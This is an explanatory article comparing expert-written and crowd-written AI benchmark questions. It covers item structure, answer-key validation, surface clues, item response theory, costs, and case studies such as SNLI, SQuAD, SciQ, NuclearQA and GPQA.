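# Expert-written and crowd-written benchmark questions: quality, validity and the qualifications of their authors

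## What benchmark questions are, who writes them and how they are judged

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consist of questions written by people. Some of these writers are crowd workers, whom researchers pay per task through an online platform without requiring any knowledge of the subject. Others are recruited as experts in a subject and usually have a degree, a post, a licence or years of practice in it. Researchers disagree about which group writes better questions, and some think authorship matters less than how carefully the questions are checked. The dispute matters because faulty questions can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, which makes published scores less trustworthy.

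Much of the evidence concerns multiple-choice questions. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reports that multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, and 71% of those OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

### The parts of an item

An item is one benchmark question together with its answer options, if it has any, and its answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), for example, contains nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. In one passage, a girl named Alice Brown returns a letter to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage, which receivers then had to pay. Sir Rowland Hill pays for her, then learns that her fiancé Tom had put signs on the envelope that told her his news for free.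 Hill later proposes a cheap stamp for the sender to buy. One question on the passage is who thought of using stamps, with the options the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom.

The story is the passage and the question is the stem. Hill is the correct option, recorded in the key as B. The three wrong options, which test designers call distractors, all come from the story. The government is the best distractor because it accepted Hill's plan, and a hasty reader may remember only that. Many items have a stem and options but no passage. Others have no options, so the model has to write a short answer.

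The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 14,079 test items in 57 subjects. The model's answer to each item was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Random guessing among four options yields about 25%, so the score overstates how much the model knew. If GPT-3 knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about a quarter of the answers. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90%.

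### Where items come from

Crowd workers wrote SQuAD and SNLI, two widely used datasets, from short texts that researchers gave them. This method is cheap. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues paid workers $1.75 per question, before platform fees, to read a passage and write two four-option questions about it.

Graduate and undergraduate students selected and copied MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Sometimes a question and its answer key have different authors. Nearly half of the 26,389 questions in *UrduMMLU* (2026), a similar benchmark in Urdu, came from exams without answer keys, so annotators familiar with the subjects supplied the answers.

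Teachers wrote the exam questions in RACE. Professional and semi-professional writers write questions for quiz competitions. In Quizbowl, an American school and college contest, an author drafts each question, a subject editor removes ambiguity and adjusts the list of acceptable answers, and a third person checks the whole set for balance and repetition.

Some benchmark makers hire specialists to write new questions in their own fields. Others put out an open call, often with prizes. Humanity's Last Exam gathered 2,500 questions this way.

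Language models now write benchmark questions too, especially where expert-written material is scarce, a shortage noted in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026). In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had models write new versions of two crowdsourced reading benchmarks. The new versions often met the original guidelines and cost much less to produce, but they were easier for other models than the human-written questions.

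*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws. Five came from crowd workers and four from student exams. A model generated one, experts and a model wrote another together, and the benchmark's own creators wrote the last.

### Three kinds of expertise

The word "expert" hides at least three kinds of knowledge, and a person may have one without the others.

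Subject knowledge, such as a surgeon's or a topologist's, lets a writer ask questions that the general public cannot answer and recognize when an answer that looks right is wrong.

Writing good test questions takes a different skill from knowing the subject. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) calls it a craft and recommends that computer scientists learn it from quiz writers. In the paper's example, a Quizbowl question about the television doctor Gregory House gives his address as 221B but says straight away that he is not Sherlock Holmes, because an experienced writer can foresee that wrong answer. Education researchers have turned much of the craft into rules. One list of 19 item-writing flaws has been in use for about two decades, though subject experts may never have seen it. It covers vague words such as "mostly", stems with more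 than one right answer, and options that do not fit the grammar of the stem.

The remaining kind of knowledge is how models exploit badly built tasks. Models pick up statistical regularities that neither the writer nor a human test-taker notices, and finding them takes some training in language or machine learning. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tried to supply this knowledge while the examples were being written. Crowd workers read a text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. After each week-long round, researchers with graduate training in syntax and semantics calculated which words predicted each of these three labels and banned several of those words from the next round. A chemist or a quiz writer might not think of doing this. Boyd-Graber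 and Börschinger concede that the trivia community does not know which questions challenge computers.

Nangia and colleagues compared crowd workers who got feedback from "experts" with crowd workers who did not. The experts were researchers in language understanding, most of whom co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is at best indirect evidence on whether physicians write good medical questions.

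### Four qualities of an item

The most basic requirement is that exactly one option is right and the key names it. Adding options can create a second right answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, includes extra distractors written by language models. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found an MMLU-Pro item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Models split between the two, so accuracy fell and the item looked harder, although it required no more knowledge of physics.

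Researchers usually test answer keys with validators, people who answer or review an item that someone else wrote, and then report how well the validators agree. Cohen's kappa is the rate at which two people agree minus the rate expected from chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. If two reviewers agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 80%, their kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of people, even if some of them skipped items. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

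A good item is also free of surface clues, which are patterns in the wording that give the answer away without the intended reasoning. Researchers look for them with a partial-input test, in which a model is given only part of the item, such as the options without the stem. Accuracy well above chance suggests a clue but does not prove one. For example, if the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model may choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a surface clue. It may also infer that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason, which is close to answering the real question. To separate the two cases, Balepur and colleagues also asked models to guess the missing stem, and counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed stem was wrong.

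Items also need some difficulty, which can be measured in several ways, described below. The last quality is validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability that the benchmark's makers say it measures. Validity depends on how a score is used, so proofreading the items cannot establish it. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) distinguishes repairing an item from improving measurement, because removing a flaw changes the item but does not by itself provide evidence about the scores it produces.

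The stamp question shows that an item can have a correct and unique key and yet be a weak test of reading comprehension. Anyone who knows some British postal history can name Rowland Hill without reading the story, and a language model trained on a large part of the web very probably can too. The item may still work well for a Chinese fourteen-year-old learning English, who is unlikely to have heard of Hill.

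### Measuring difficulty

Model accuracy is the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain. If models answer 60% of one set correctly and 90% of another, the first is harder for them. For a single item, the equivalent is the share of models that get it right. But low accuracy can come from either a demanding question or a wrong answer key, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. Balepur and colleagues (2025) point out that an item only the best model solves has the same success rate as one only the worst model solves, although the second pattern suggests an error in the item.

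The human–model gap, human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same items, partly corrects for wrong answer keys, since they lower human accuracy too. Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers to each of about 500 items per writing method. They used four of these answers and the writer's own to set the key, and took the majority of the other six as the human response. On questions from crowd workers who had no special guidance, people scored 95.9% and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 87.2%, a gap of 8.7 points. The gap was 7.0 points on the items where the annotators were unanimous. Dropping the disputed items removes ambiguous questions, but probably also some that were merely hard.

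The gap between model and human scores also depends on which humans take the test. On MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, partly from the results of top exam candidates and partly by educated guess. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is 9.4 points above the crowd workers and 45.9 points below the expert estimate.

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. In its three-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

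P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here exp is the exponential function, θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker, which may be a person or an AI model, and b is the difficulty of the item on the same scale. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter c is the chance of success for a test-taker with almost no ability. On a four-option item, c should be about 0.25 if weak test-takers guess blindly.

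Suppose an item has a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.25, and a model has ability θ = 2. Then a(θ − b) is 1.5 and exp(−1.5) is about 0.223. The fraction is 0.75 / 1.223, or 0.613, and adding the floor of 0.25 gives P = 0.863. The table compares this item with one that differs only in its low discrimination.

| Ability θ | P when a = 1.5 | P when a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
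| 2 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Both items have the same difficulty, but the right-hand one barely separates the weakest model from the strongest. A benchmark with many such items needs more questions to tell systems apart. In a simulation by Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2,500 questions were enough to distinguish two systems when every question discriminated between them, but 15,000 were needed when three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly keyed. Low discrimination can also be a sign that an item's answer key is wrong. Many of the low-discrimination items examined in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) had wrong labels.

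Researchers estimate these parameters by giving the same items to many models, recording which answers are right, and using software to find the values that best fit the results. Nangia and colleagues used 90 models and obtained guessing parameters from 0.03 to 0.74. At 0.74, even a very weak model answers correctly about three times in four, which on a four-option item may mean that the item contains a surface clue.

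Simpler versions of the formula leave out c, or both c and a. Whether this does harm depends on the question format. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the formula with and without c to select the most informative half of a benchmark. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the overlap was 0.92 for open-ended mathematics problems but only 0.59 for multiple-choice items, where a guess is more likely to be right.

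The estimates can also be unstable, because a benchmark typically has many items and comparatively few models to test them on. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination. When the model was fitted again on a different split of the data, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination. Statistical constraints on extreme values raised this to 68%.

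## The case for crowd-written questions

The first argument for using crowd workers is quantity. Most language models of the 2010s had to learn each task from examples, and expert-written sets of a few hundred or a few thousand were too small for this. Crowd workers could quickly write hundreds of thousands of examples for a few cents to a few dollars each. Defenders of the method also value variety, since thousands of people have more experiences and more ways of phrasing things than a handful of researchers. They argue that questions about everyday language and common sense don't require specialists, because almost every adult has the knowledge being tested.

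### From labelling to writing

Before crowdsourcing, trained annotators produced most of the data in language research by marking up sentences for grammar or meaning, which was slow and expensive. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, offered an alternative. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace the experts, using five labelling tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten new labels per item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

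In one task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another, but the averaged ratings of several workers did as well as an expert's. This took four workers on average, ranging from two for anger to nine for surprise, though for fear even ten workers fell just short. In another task, workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used. The expert had labeled a sentence about the Egyptian president as referring to the head of a company, and the workers rejected that label nine to one.

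Having more people vote on an answer reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse. If five people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each of them right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

Snow and colleagues used only tasks with multiple-choice or numeric answers. A researcher can average ten ratings of a headline, but not ten questions about it. Writing a question is also harder than labelling, because the writer has to think of something worth asking, make sure that exactly one answer is right, and invent plausible wrong answers. There is no existing expert answer to compare the new question with, and any bad habit of the writer directly affects it.

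The 2008 result is therefore better evidence for using crowd workers as validators than for using them as authors. Researchers had little direct evidence to go on when they moved from asking crowd workers to label examples to asking them to write examples. Nangia and colleagues reported in 2021 that researchers usually ran pilots but rarely published what they learned. The group knew of no earlier study that directly tested how the design of a crowdsourcing task affects the quality of language-understanding data.

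### SNLI and SQuAD

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier hand-labelled sets for this task typically had fewer than a thousand examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected SNLI's 570,152 sentence pairs from about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers, as they report in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

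Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", a sentence about puppies chasing a stick, and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

Because both captions described one photo, workers could assume that they were about the same event, which had been unclear in earlier datasets. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The researchers used their expertise to design a task that any fluent speaker could do.

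Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI, giving each of these pairs five labels, including the writer's own. At least three labels agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. The majority label differed from the writer's on 6.8%. Bowman and colleagues found some validators guessing at random in an early batch, deleted their work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted people, far fewer than had written the pairs.

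*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers had to have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, have an acceptance rate of 97% and be located in the United States or Canada. They spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. For a paragraph on rain and snow, one question was "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "gravity". The website disabled copying and pasting to encourage workers to use their own words.

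Highlighting made the answer key easy to check because every answer had to be in the paragraph. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of the questions themselves, they still found that 6.1% had no unique answer or had an answer they disagreed with.

The method is also repeatable. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes repeating the original collection almost exactly on Mechanical Turk, with the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. Models scored roughly the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones. When a model may have seen the original questions in training, researchers can therefore produce a comparable new set at little cost.

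The argument from scale, however, was mostly about training. Bowman and colleagues set aside 550,152 of their pairs for training and only 10,000 for the final test. Today's models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text, and a benchmark with a few thousand good items can distinguish between them. Scale is therefore a weaker reason to have crowd workers write benchmarks than it was in 2015.

### Science questions from people who are not scientists

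School science is a harder case because the writers may not know the science. In *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) designed the task on the assumption that crowd workers had no expertise in the subject. Their dataset, SciQ, has 13,679 questions and cost $10,415.

A program selected suitable paragraphs from 28 science textbooks, ranging from elementary school to introductory college level. One worker earned 30 cents for choosing one of three paragraphs and writing a question that it answered. A second worker earned 20 cents for judging whether the question could appear in a school exam and supplying three wrong options. A model trained on real exam questions suggested six wrong options, and the worker could use at most two. For a question about which element amines contain (the answer is nitrogen), the suggestions included oxygen and hydrogen,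 but also "soil". The model supplied about 36% of the wrong options in the finished dataset.

Welbl and colleagues tested whether people could tell SciQ's crowd-written questions from real science exam questions. They drew 100 questions from each source, showed people one of each, and asked which was more likely to be the real exam question. People chose correctly 55% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

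This result is weaker than it sounds. If one person judged each of 100 pairs, a score of 55% is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 65%, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The judges were also crowd workers, who could tell whether a question sounded like an exam question but were less qualified than a science teacher to check its answer key.

One SciQ question asks for the least dangerous radioactive decay. The answer key says alpha decay, as does the textbook paragraph the question was based on. A physicist would first ask whether the source is inside or outside the body. Skin stops alpha particles, but inside the body they do more damage than beta or gamma radiation of the same energy. The multiple-choice version of SciQ omits the paragraph, so the question doesn't specify which case is meant.

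Training results give better evidence that SciQ resembles real exams. Adding it to real fourth-grade exam questions as training data raised two models' accuracy on other fourth-grade exam questions by 4.3 and 7.8 points. For eighth-grade questions, the gains were 1.8 and 3.3 points. When Welbl and colleagues had earlier tried training on purely machine-made questions, accuracy fell. SciQ may still be somewhat easier than real exams, since Aristo, a science question-answering system, scored 77.4% on SciQ and 71.3% on real exams.

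A lack of expertise can even help when writing the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) proposes giving crowd workers a question without options and collecting their wrong answers. If several people make the same mistake, it probably reflects a common misconception, which a subject expert might not have thought of. The method suits tests for people, but language models may not make the same mistakes.

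### Common sense and local custom

The argument for crowd workers is strongest when questions test common knowledge. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) defines common sense in its annotation guidelines as what an average adult can be expected to know without formal education or technical expertise. Annotators judge, among other things, whether most adults would agree with an answer. Under this definition, wide agreement is itself evidence that the answer key is right, and academic expertise gives an annotator's vote no extra weight.

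Several of the best-known tests of common sense come from crowd workers. According to *CommonWhy* (2026), the workers who wrote CommonsenseQA received an everyday concept and several related ones, and wrote questions that only one of the related concepts would answer. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions. It counts 21,000 in PIQA (everyday physical actions), 38,000 in Social IQa (social situations) and 44,000 in WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to.

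The crowd is less varied than you might expect from the number of workers. Snow and colleagues observed that a small number of workers usually do a large part of a task. SQuAD's location rule also excluded most of the world, which matters when the questions are about everyday life. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in different regions of India questions such as whether gifts from guests are opened in front of them or later. It accepted only participants who had spent more than half their lives in the region.

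BLEnD, a benchmark on everyday life in different countries, bases its answer key on what local people say. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version that covers 33 combinations of language and culture. Native speakers wrote the original questions, for example on when people in a region usually have dinner. Other native speakers answered them from their own experience, and the multiple-choice version counts the most common local answer as correct. Project leaders recruited about five people for each language added in 2026, so two matching answers can be enough to decide which answer is correct.

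For BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues used Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, to find people to answer questions in Japanese, French and Australian English. They had to find people themselves for languages with few speakers on the platform.

### What an item costs

The price of a question depends on who writes it and what else the price includes. The prices in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

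| Items | Cost per item | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | $0.12 | Writing only, at $9 an hour and five questions per paragraph |
| SciQ | $0.76 | The whole budget |
| Nangia and colleagues, untrained crowd workers | $1.75 | Writing, without platform fees |
| Nangia and colleagues, expert-trained crowd workers | $4.23 | Writing, training and the experts' time |
| GPQA | Nearly $200 | About two hours of specialist time for writing and checking |

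Pay explains part of the cost difference among the crowd-written sets. Nangia and colleagues aimed for at least $15 an hour, against $9 for SQuAD. Their trained writers cost more because experts graded several rounds of practice questions, which the researchers then discarded. After training, each further question cost $1.75 again. The extra $2.48 per question comes to about $3,900 for the group's 1,580 questions. If the same writers could produce 10,000 questions without further training, the cost would fall to about $2.14 each, but a few people's habits could then shape the whole dataset.

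Specialists wrote GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Each question took two hours of work, roughly half an hour for writing and the rest for validation. At nearly $100 an hour, writing alone cost almost $50 per question, about 12 times as much as a question from a trained crowd worker and 28 times as much as one from an untrained worker. Checking crowd-written questions also costs much less. Nangia and colleagues paid 75 cents for each check of a pair of questions.

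GPQA cost about $120,000 in total, which would have paid for more than 68,000 questions from untrained crowd workers, but those would not have replaced GPQA's questions. A crowd-written reading question comes with a passage that any careful reader can use to confirm the answer. GPQA questions have no passage, so their writers must already know the answers, and few people can check them. Paying crowd workers more would not give them that knowledge. Specialist rates would be wasted on a question about why a character in a story is embarrassed, because a physicist's training does not help much with it.

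### The limit of the method

Defenders of crowd authorship accept that workers cannot supply correct answers they do not know. Each of the large datasets avoided this problem by giving workers the knowledge they needed in a caption, an encyclopedia paragraph or a textbook. OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, gave workers one science fact at a time. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) describes how a worker thought of a common fact to go with it and wrote a four-option question that combined the two. In the title's example, the science fact is that metals conduct electricity, and the common fact, which anyone could supply, is that a suit of armor is made of metal.

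Questions that crowd workers write from a source text can combine or rephrase its contents but rarely go far beyond them, and any mistake in the source passes into the answer key. Crowd validators are unlikely to catch such a mistake because they have the same gaps in their knowledge as the writers, and putting the answer to a vote makes shared errors worse.

Crowd-written questions also have weaknesses unrelated to subject knowledge. Nangia and colleagues note that the work is monotonous, which makes it repetitive and error-prone, and that platforms can reward speed over care. Parrish and colleagues observe that the resulting datasets often have systematic gaps, and SNLI has well-known surface clues. Parrish and colleagues still used crowd workers as writers in their own study, because crowd-written data are much easier to produce in quantity.

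### Crowd-written questions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older datasets, especially for small models, because questions that are easy for the best models can still separate small ones. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a study of how to choose training text, compares the resulting models on PIQA, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, among other datasets. Researchers also use the older datasets to study testing itself. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), which tries to explain in words why some questions are harder than others, uses 5,000 models' answers to WinoGrande.

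New collections of questions by non-specialists focus on languages and cultures, and their makers choose writers more carefully than the makers of SNLI did. *ScopeBench* (2026) used a crowdsourcing survey to ask residents of 49 countries to describe behavior that is acceptable or unacceptable in their country but may be unfamiliar to outsiders. Researchers who knew the cultures checked the responses. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which tests AI agents that search the web, recruited native or near-native speakers of each language to write its questions. The writers attended a training presentation and had to submit acceptable samples before they could start, and the best writers became the validators.

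*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,191 riddles from 167 unpaid volunteers in 62 communities. Volunteers had to identify with their community, speak its language well and know basic English, but they needed no degree or other credential. Another native speaker checked each riddle. In one German riddle, the solver must name "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, which they call *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate.

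The best model solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those from the Lumasaba and Mongondow communities. People without credentials can therefore still write questions that the strongest models usually get wrong, if they know things that few people have written down. Scores for individual communities are less reliable, because most communities had only one or two writers, and a low score may partly reflect one person's taste in riddles. Of the 76 writers who answered a survey, 39.5% had used AI to brainstorm and 5.3% to rephrase or co-write riddles. Paid crowd workers may also use AI without saying so.

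## The case for expert-written questions

One argument for using experts is that, beyond school level and without a source text to draw on, only a specialist can think of a question worth asking, be sure of the answer and invent wrong options that would tempt someone who half understands the subject.

A separate argument is that good questions come from people who have written and tested many of them. The two arguments can favor different people, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

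### A hundred questions on nuclear science

Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, relied on the argument from knowledge when they built *NuclearQA*, a benchmark for nuclear science. They tried software that extracts questions from text but found the questions too poor, and they doubted that questions a model could write would truly test similar models. They also rejected crowdsourcing because the field was too technical for the general public. Specialists therefore wrote every question, and the researchers accepted a benchmark of only 100 questions for the sake of quality.

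An earlier nuclear dataset, NQuAD, paired each question with a paragraph that contained the answer, so a model needed only to understand the paragraph. NuclearQA's questions come without such a paragraph. One asks how many uranium-235 atoms are in a cubic centimeter of natural uranium. Answering it requires the density of uranium (about 19 grams per cubic centimeter), the mass of a uranium atom and the share of atoms that are uranium-235 (about 0.7%). The answer is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰. Another question asks why some reactors have poison rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction.

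Not every question needed a specialist to write it. One was how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom has, which anyone with a periodic table can work out by subtracting 92 from 238. The specialists rated 31 questions easy, 33 medium and 36 hard, judging difficulty within nuclear science rather than for a model. The argument that question writers need expert knowledge applies mainly to the harder ones.

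Marking the answers also took expertise. Three quarters of the questions have short answers, but automatic scoring still failed on them. A program that compares text might give half credit for "H" as the symbol for helium, which is He. A program that compares numbers might accept 7.99 as the atomic number of oxygen, although an atom cannot have a fraction of a proton. A specialist therefore graded every response on a five-point scale, from nonsensical to correct. Grading by hand makes each new model expensive to test.

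The best of the four models tested, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, answered 27 questions fully correctly, and the next best answered 16. With 100 questions, a score of 27% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank models of similar ability. Acharya and colleagues describe extensive checking and editing. But they do not report how often a second specialist without the answer key reached the same answers, so their case for the questions' quality rests mostly on who wrote them.

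### How GPQA's makers tested their questions

The makers of GPQA did measure agreement between specialists. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. They went through the following steps:

1. A specialist wrote a four-option question and explained the answer.
2. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback.
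3. The writer revised the question once.
4. Another specialist in the field answered the revised version and also gave feedback, but the writer did not revise it again.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with unrestricted use of the web.

The outsiders were doctoral candidates in other subjects, according to *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an article in the newsletter From the New World. They could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Without the time and the bonuses, their wrong answers would have been weak evidence that the questions were hard, because people who hurry or don't care also get easy questions wrong.

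The makers then selected the "diamond" subset, on which most AI developers report results. A question qualified if both expert validators chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to get it wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 198 diamond questions out of 448.

The selection rule uses two tests because neither is enough alone. Experts can agree on the answer to a trivial question, and outsiders will fail a question whose answer key is wrong. The table shows what each combination of results suggests.

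| | Most outsiders choose the keyed answer | Most outsiders miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts choose it | Probably sound but too easy | Probably sound and hard |
| Both experts miss it | Possibly a surface clue, or luck | Wrong key, unclear wording, or too hard even for experts |

Outsiders chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they found some answers and guessed at the rest, they found only about 12%. This is good evidence that the answers were hard to look up across the set as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single question, because only three outsiders tried each one. If 60% of outsiders could answer a question, at least two of the three would still miss it about 35% of the time, and it could then enter the diamond subset as a question that outsiders cannot answer.

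### How often the experts agreed

Expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time on all the questions collected, before any selection. The makers read the validators' comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of these cases the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own, such as a slip in a calculation. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

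This second figure corrects for errors by the validators, not errors in the questions, although *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as expert accuracy after removing questions that the experts had found to be flawed. The remaining 26% includes both bad questions and good questions that a validator got wrong without realizing or admitting it. It is impossible to tell from the comments how many there are of each.

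GPQA's lead author concluded that up to about a third of all the collected questions might contain mistakes, and expected some mistakes in the diamond subset too. Although the experts ended up agreeing on every diamond question, a validator can choose the keyed answer for a bad reason or share a misconception with the writer. The lead author therefore put the share of sound diamond questions between 74% and 100%. The author guessed that false agreement was rare but had not measured it, which would probably require writers and validators to meet and compare their reasoning on every question.

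The share of flawed questions that pass validation depends heavily on why validators agree with the answer key. For a rough calculation, suppose that 26% of the collected questions are flawed and that each validator chooses the keyed answer 65% of the time overall. If validators choose the keyed answer to a flawed question only by luck, one time in four, both will choose it one time in sixteen, and about 3% of the questions that pass both validators will be flawed. But if the flawed questions rest on misconceptions that specialists share, each validator might choose the keyed answer to those questions 60% of the time, and about 22% of the questions that pass would be flawed.

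Experts can also agree on the answer to a badly worded question. One physics question in GPQA asks for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe a process, such as noise, acting on a state, so a state does not have any. The first validator liked the question and said that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions and eliminating the rest. The second validator pointed out the faulty wording, but only after the single round of revision. A physicist who saw the question after publication also found an error in it but could still tell which answer the writer intended.

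### Later checks of the diamond subset

Other specialists have since reviewed the diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with errors marked in them. Of its 20 expert validators, 17 had completed a PhD in a relevant field. They disagreed with the original writers on seven of the 198 questions, or 3.5%. On several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt. But the reviewers worked from solutions built on the writers' explanations, so they knew the intended answers. People are more likely to accept an answer they have been given than to reach it themselves, so the true error rate may well be higher.

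Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys without asking specialists. They gave seven benchmarks to 114 models and flagged items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the keyed answer. They then used a strong language model to check the flagged items, and it marked the key as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious.

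Only six of the 165 GPQA diamond questions in the analysis showed this pattern, in which weak models chose almost at random while strong models converged on one plausible option that the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong, or the specialist may have written an excellent distractor, since GPQA's wrong options are supposed to attract people who know something but not enough. Land and Bikel did not count these questions as errors, because they thought that people outside the field could not judge the answers reliably.

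The most suspicious of the six questions is about what a chemist should do before simulating how an imaginary drug molecule, which can take several forms, binds to its target. The official answer is to combine computer predictions with preliminary laboratory tests. Stronger models tended to choose analyzing all the forms and prioritizing those most likely to be active, based on their physical and chemical properties. The answer depends on professional judgment about good practice, so specialists could reasonably disagree about it.

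Model scores also suggest, indirectly, that most of the keyed answers are right. By September 2026 the best model chose the keyed answer on 95% of diamond questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test results. It is therefore unlikely that a quarter of the keyed answers are wrong, unless models have memorized them or learned to predict the writers' mistakes.

### What quiz writers know

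Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's paper on trivia makes the argument from craft most fully. They compare a benchmark to a quiz tournament. In both, someone writes questions, contestants answer them, and the organizers declare a winner. Tournament organizers have done this for decades in front of players who complain when a question is unfair. Benchmark makers get no such complaints from the models they test, so they can publish an unfair question without finding out that it is unfair.

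Many of the quiz writers' habits help avoid ambiguity. Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, includes a question about which year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The accepted answers are 1960 and 1980, which assumes that the question is about men's ice hockey. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, but a model that gives either of those years is marked wrong. Quiz style guides require writers to state early on what kind of answer they want, down to whether a date needs the day, the month or only the year.

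Quiz writers also decide in advance which answers to accept. The answer to one physics question is potential energy. In the notes, the writer tells the moderator to accept specific types such as electrical potential energy, to ask for more detail if a player says "energy", and to reject "potential", which is a different quantity. Benchmarks often list only one accepted answer. One question in SearchQA, a dataset drawn from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, asks for the author of an article about riverboat days. The listed answer is Mark Twain, so most automatic scoring would mark his real name, Samuel Clemens, as wrong.

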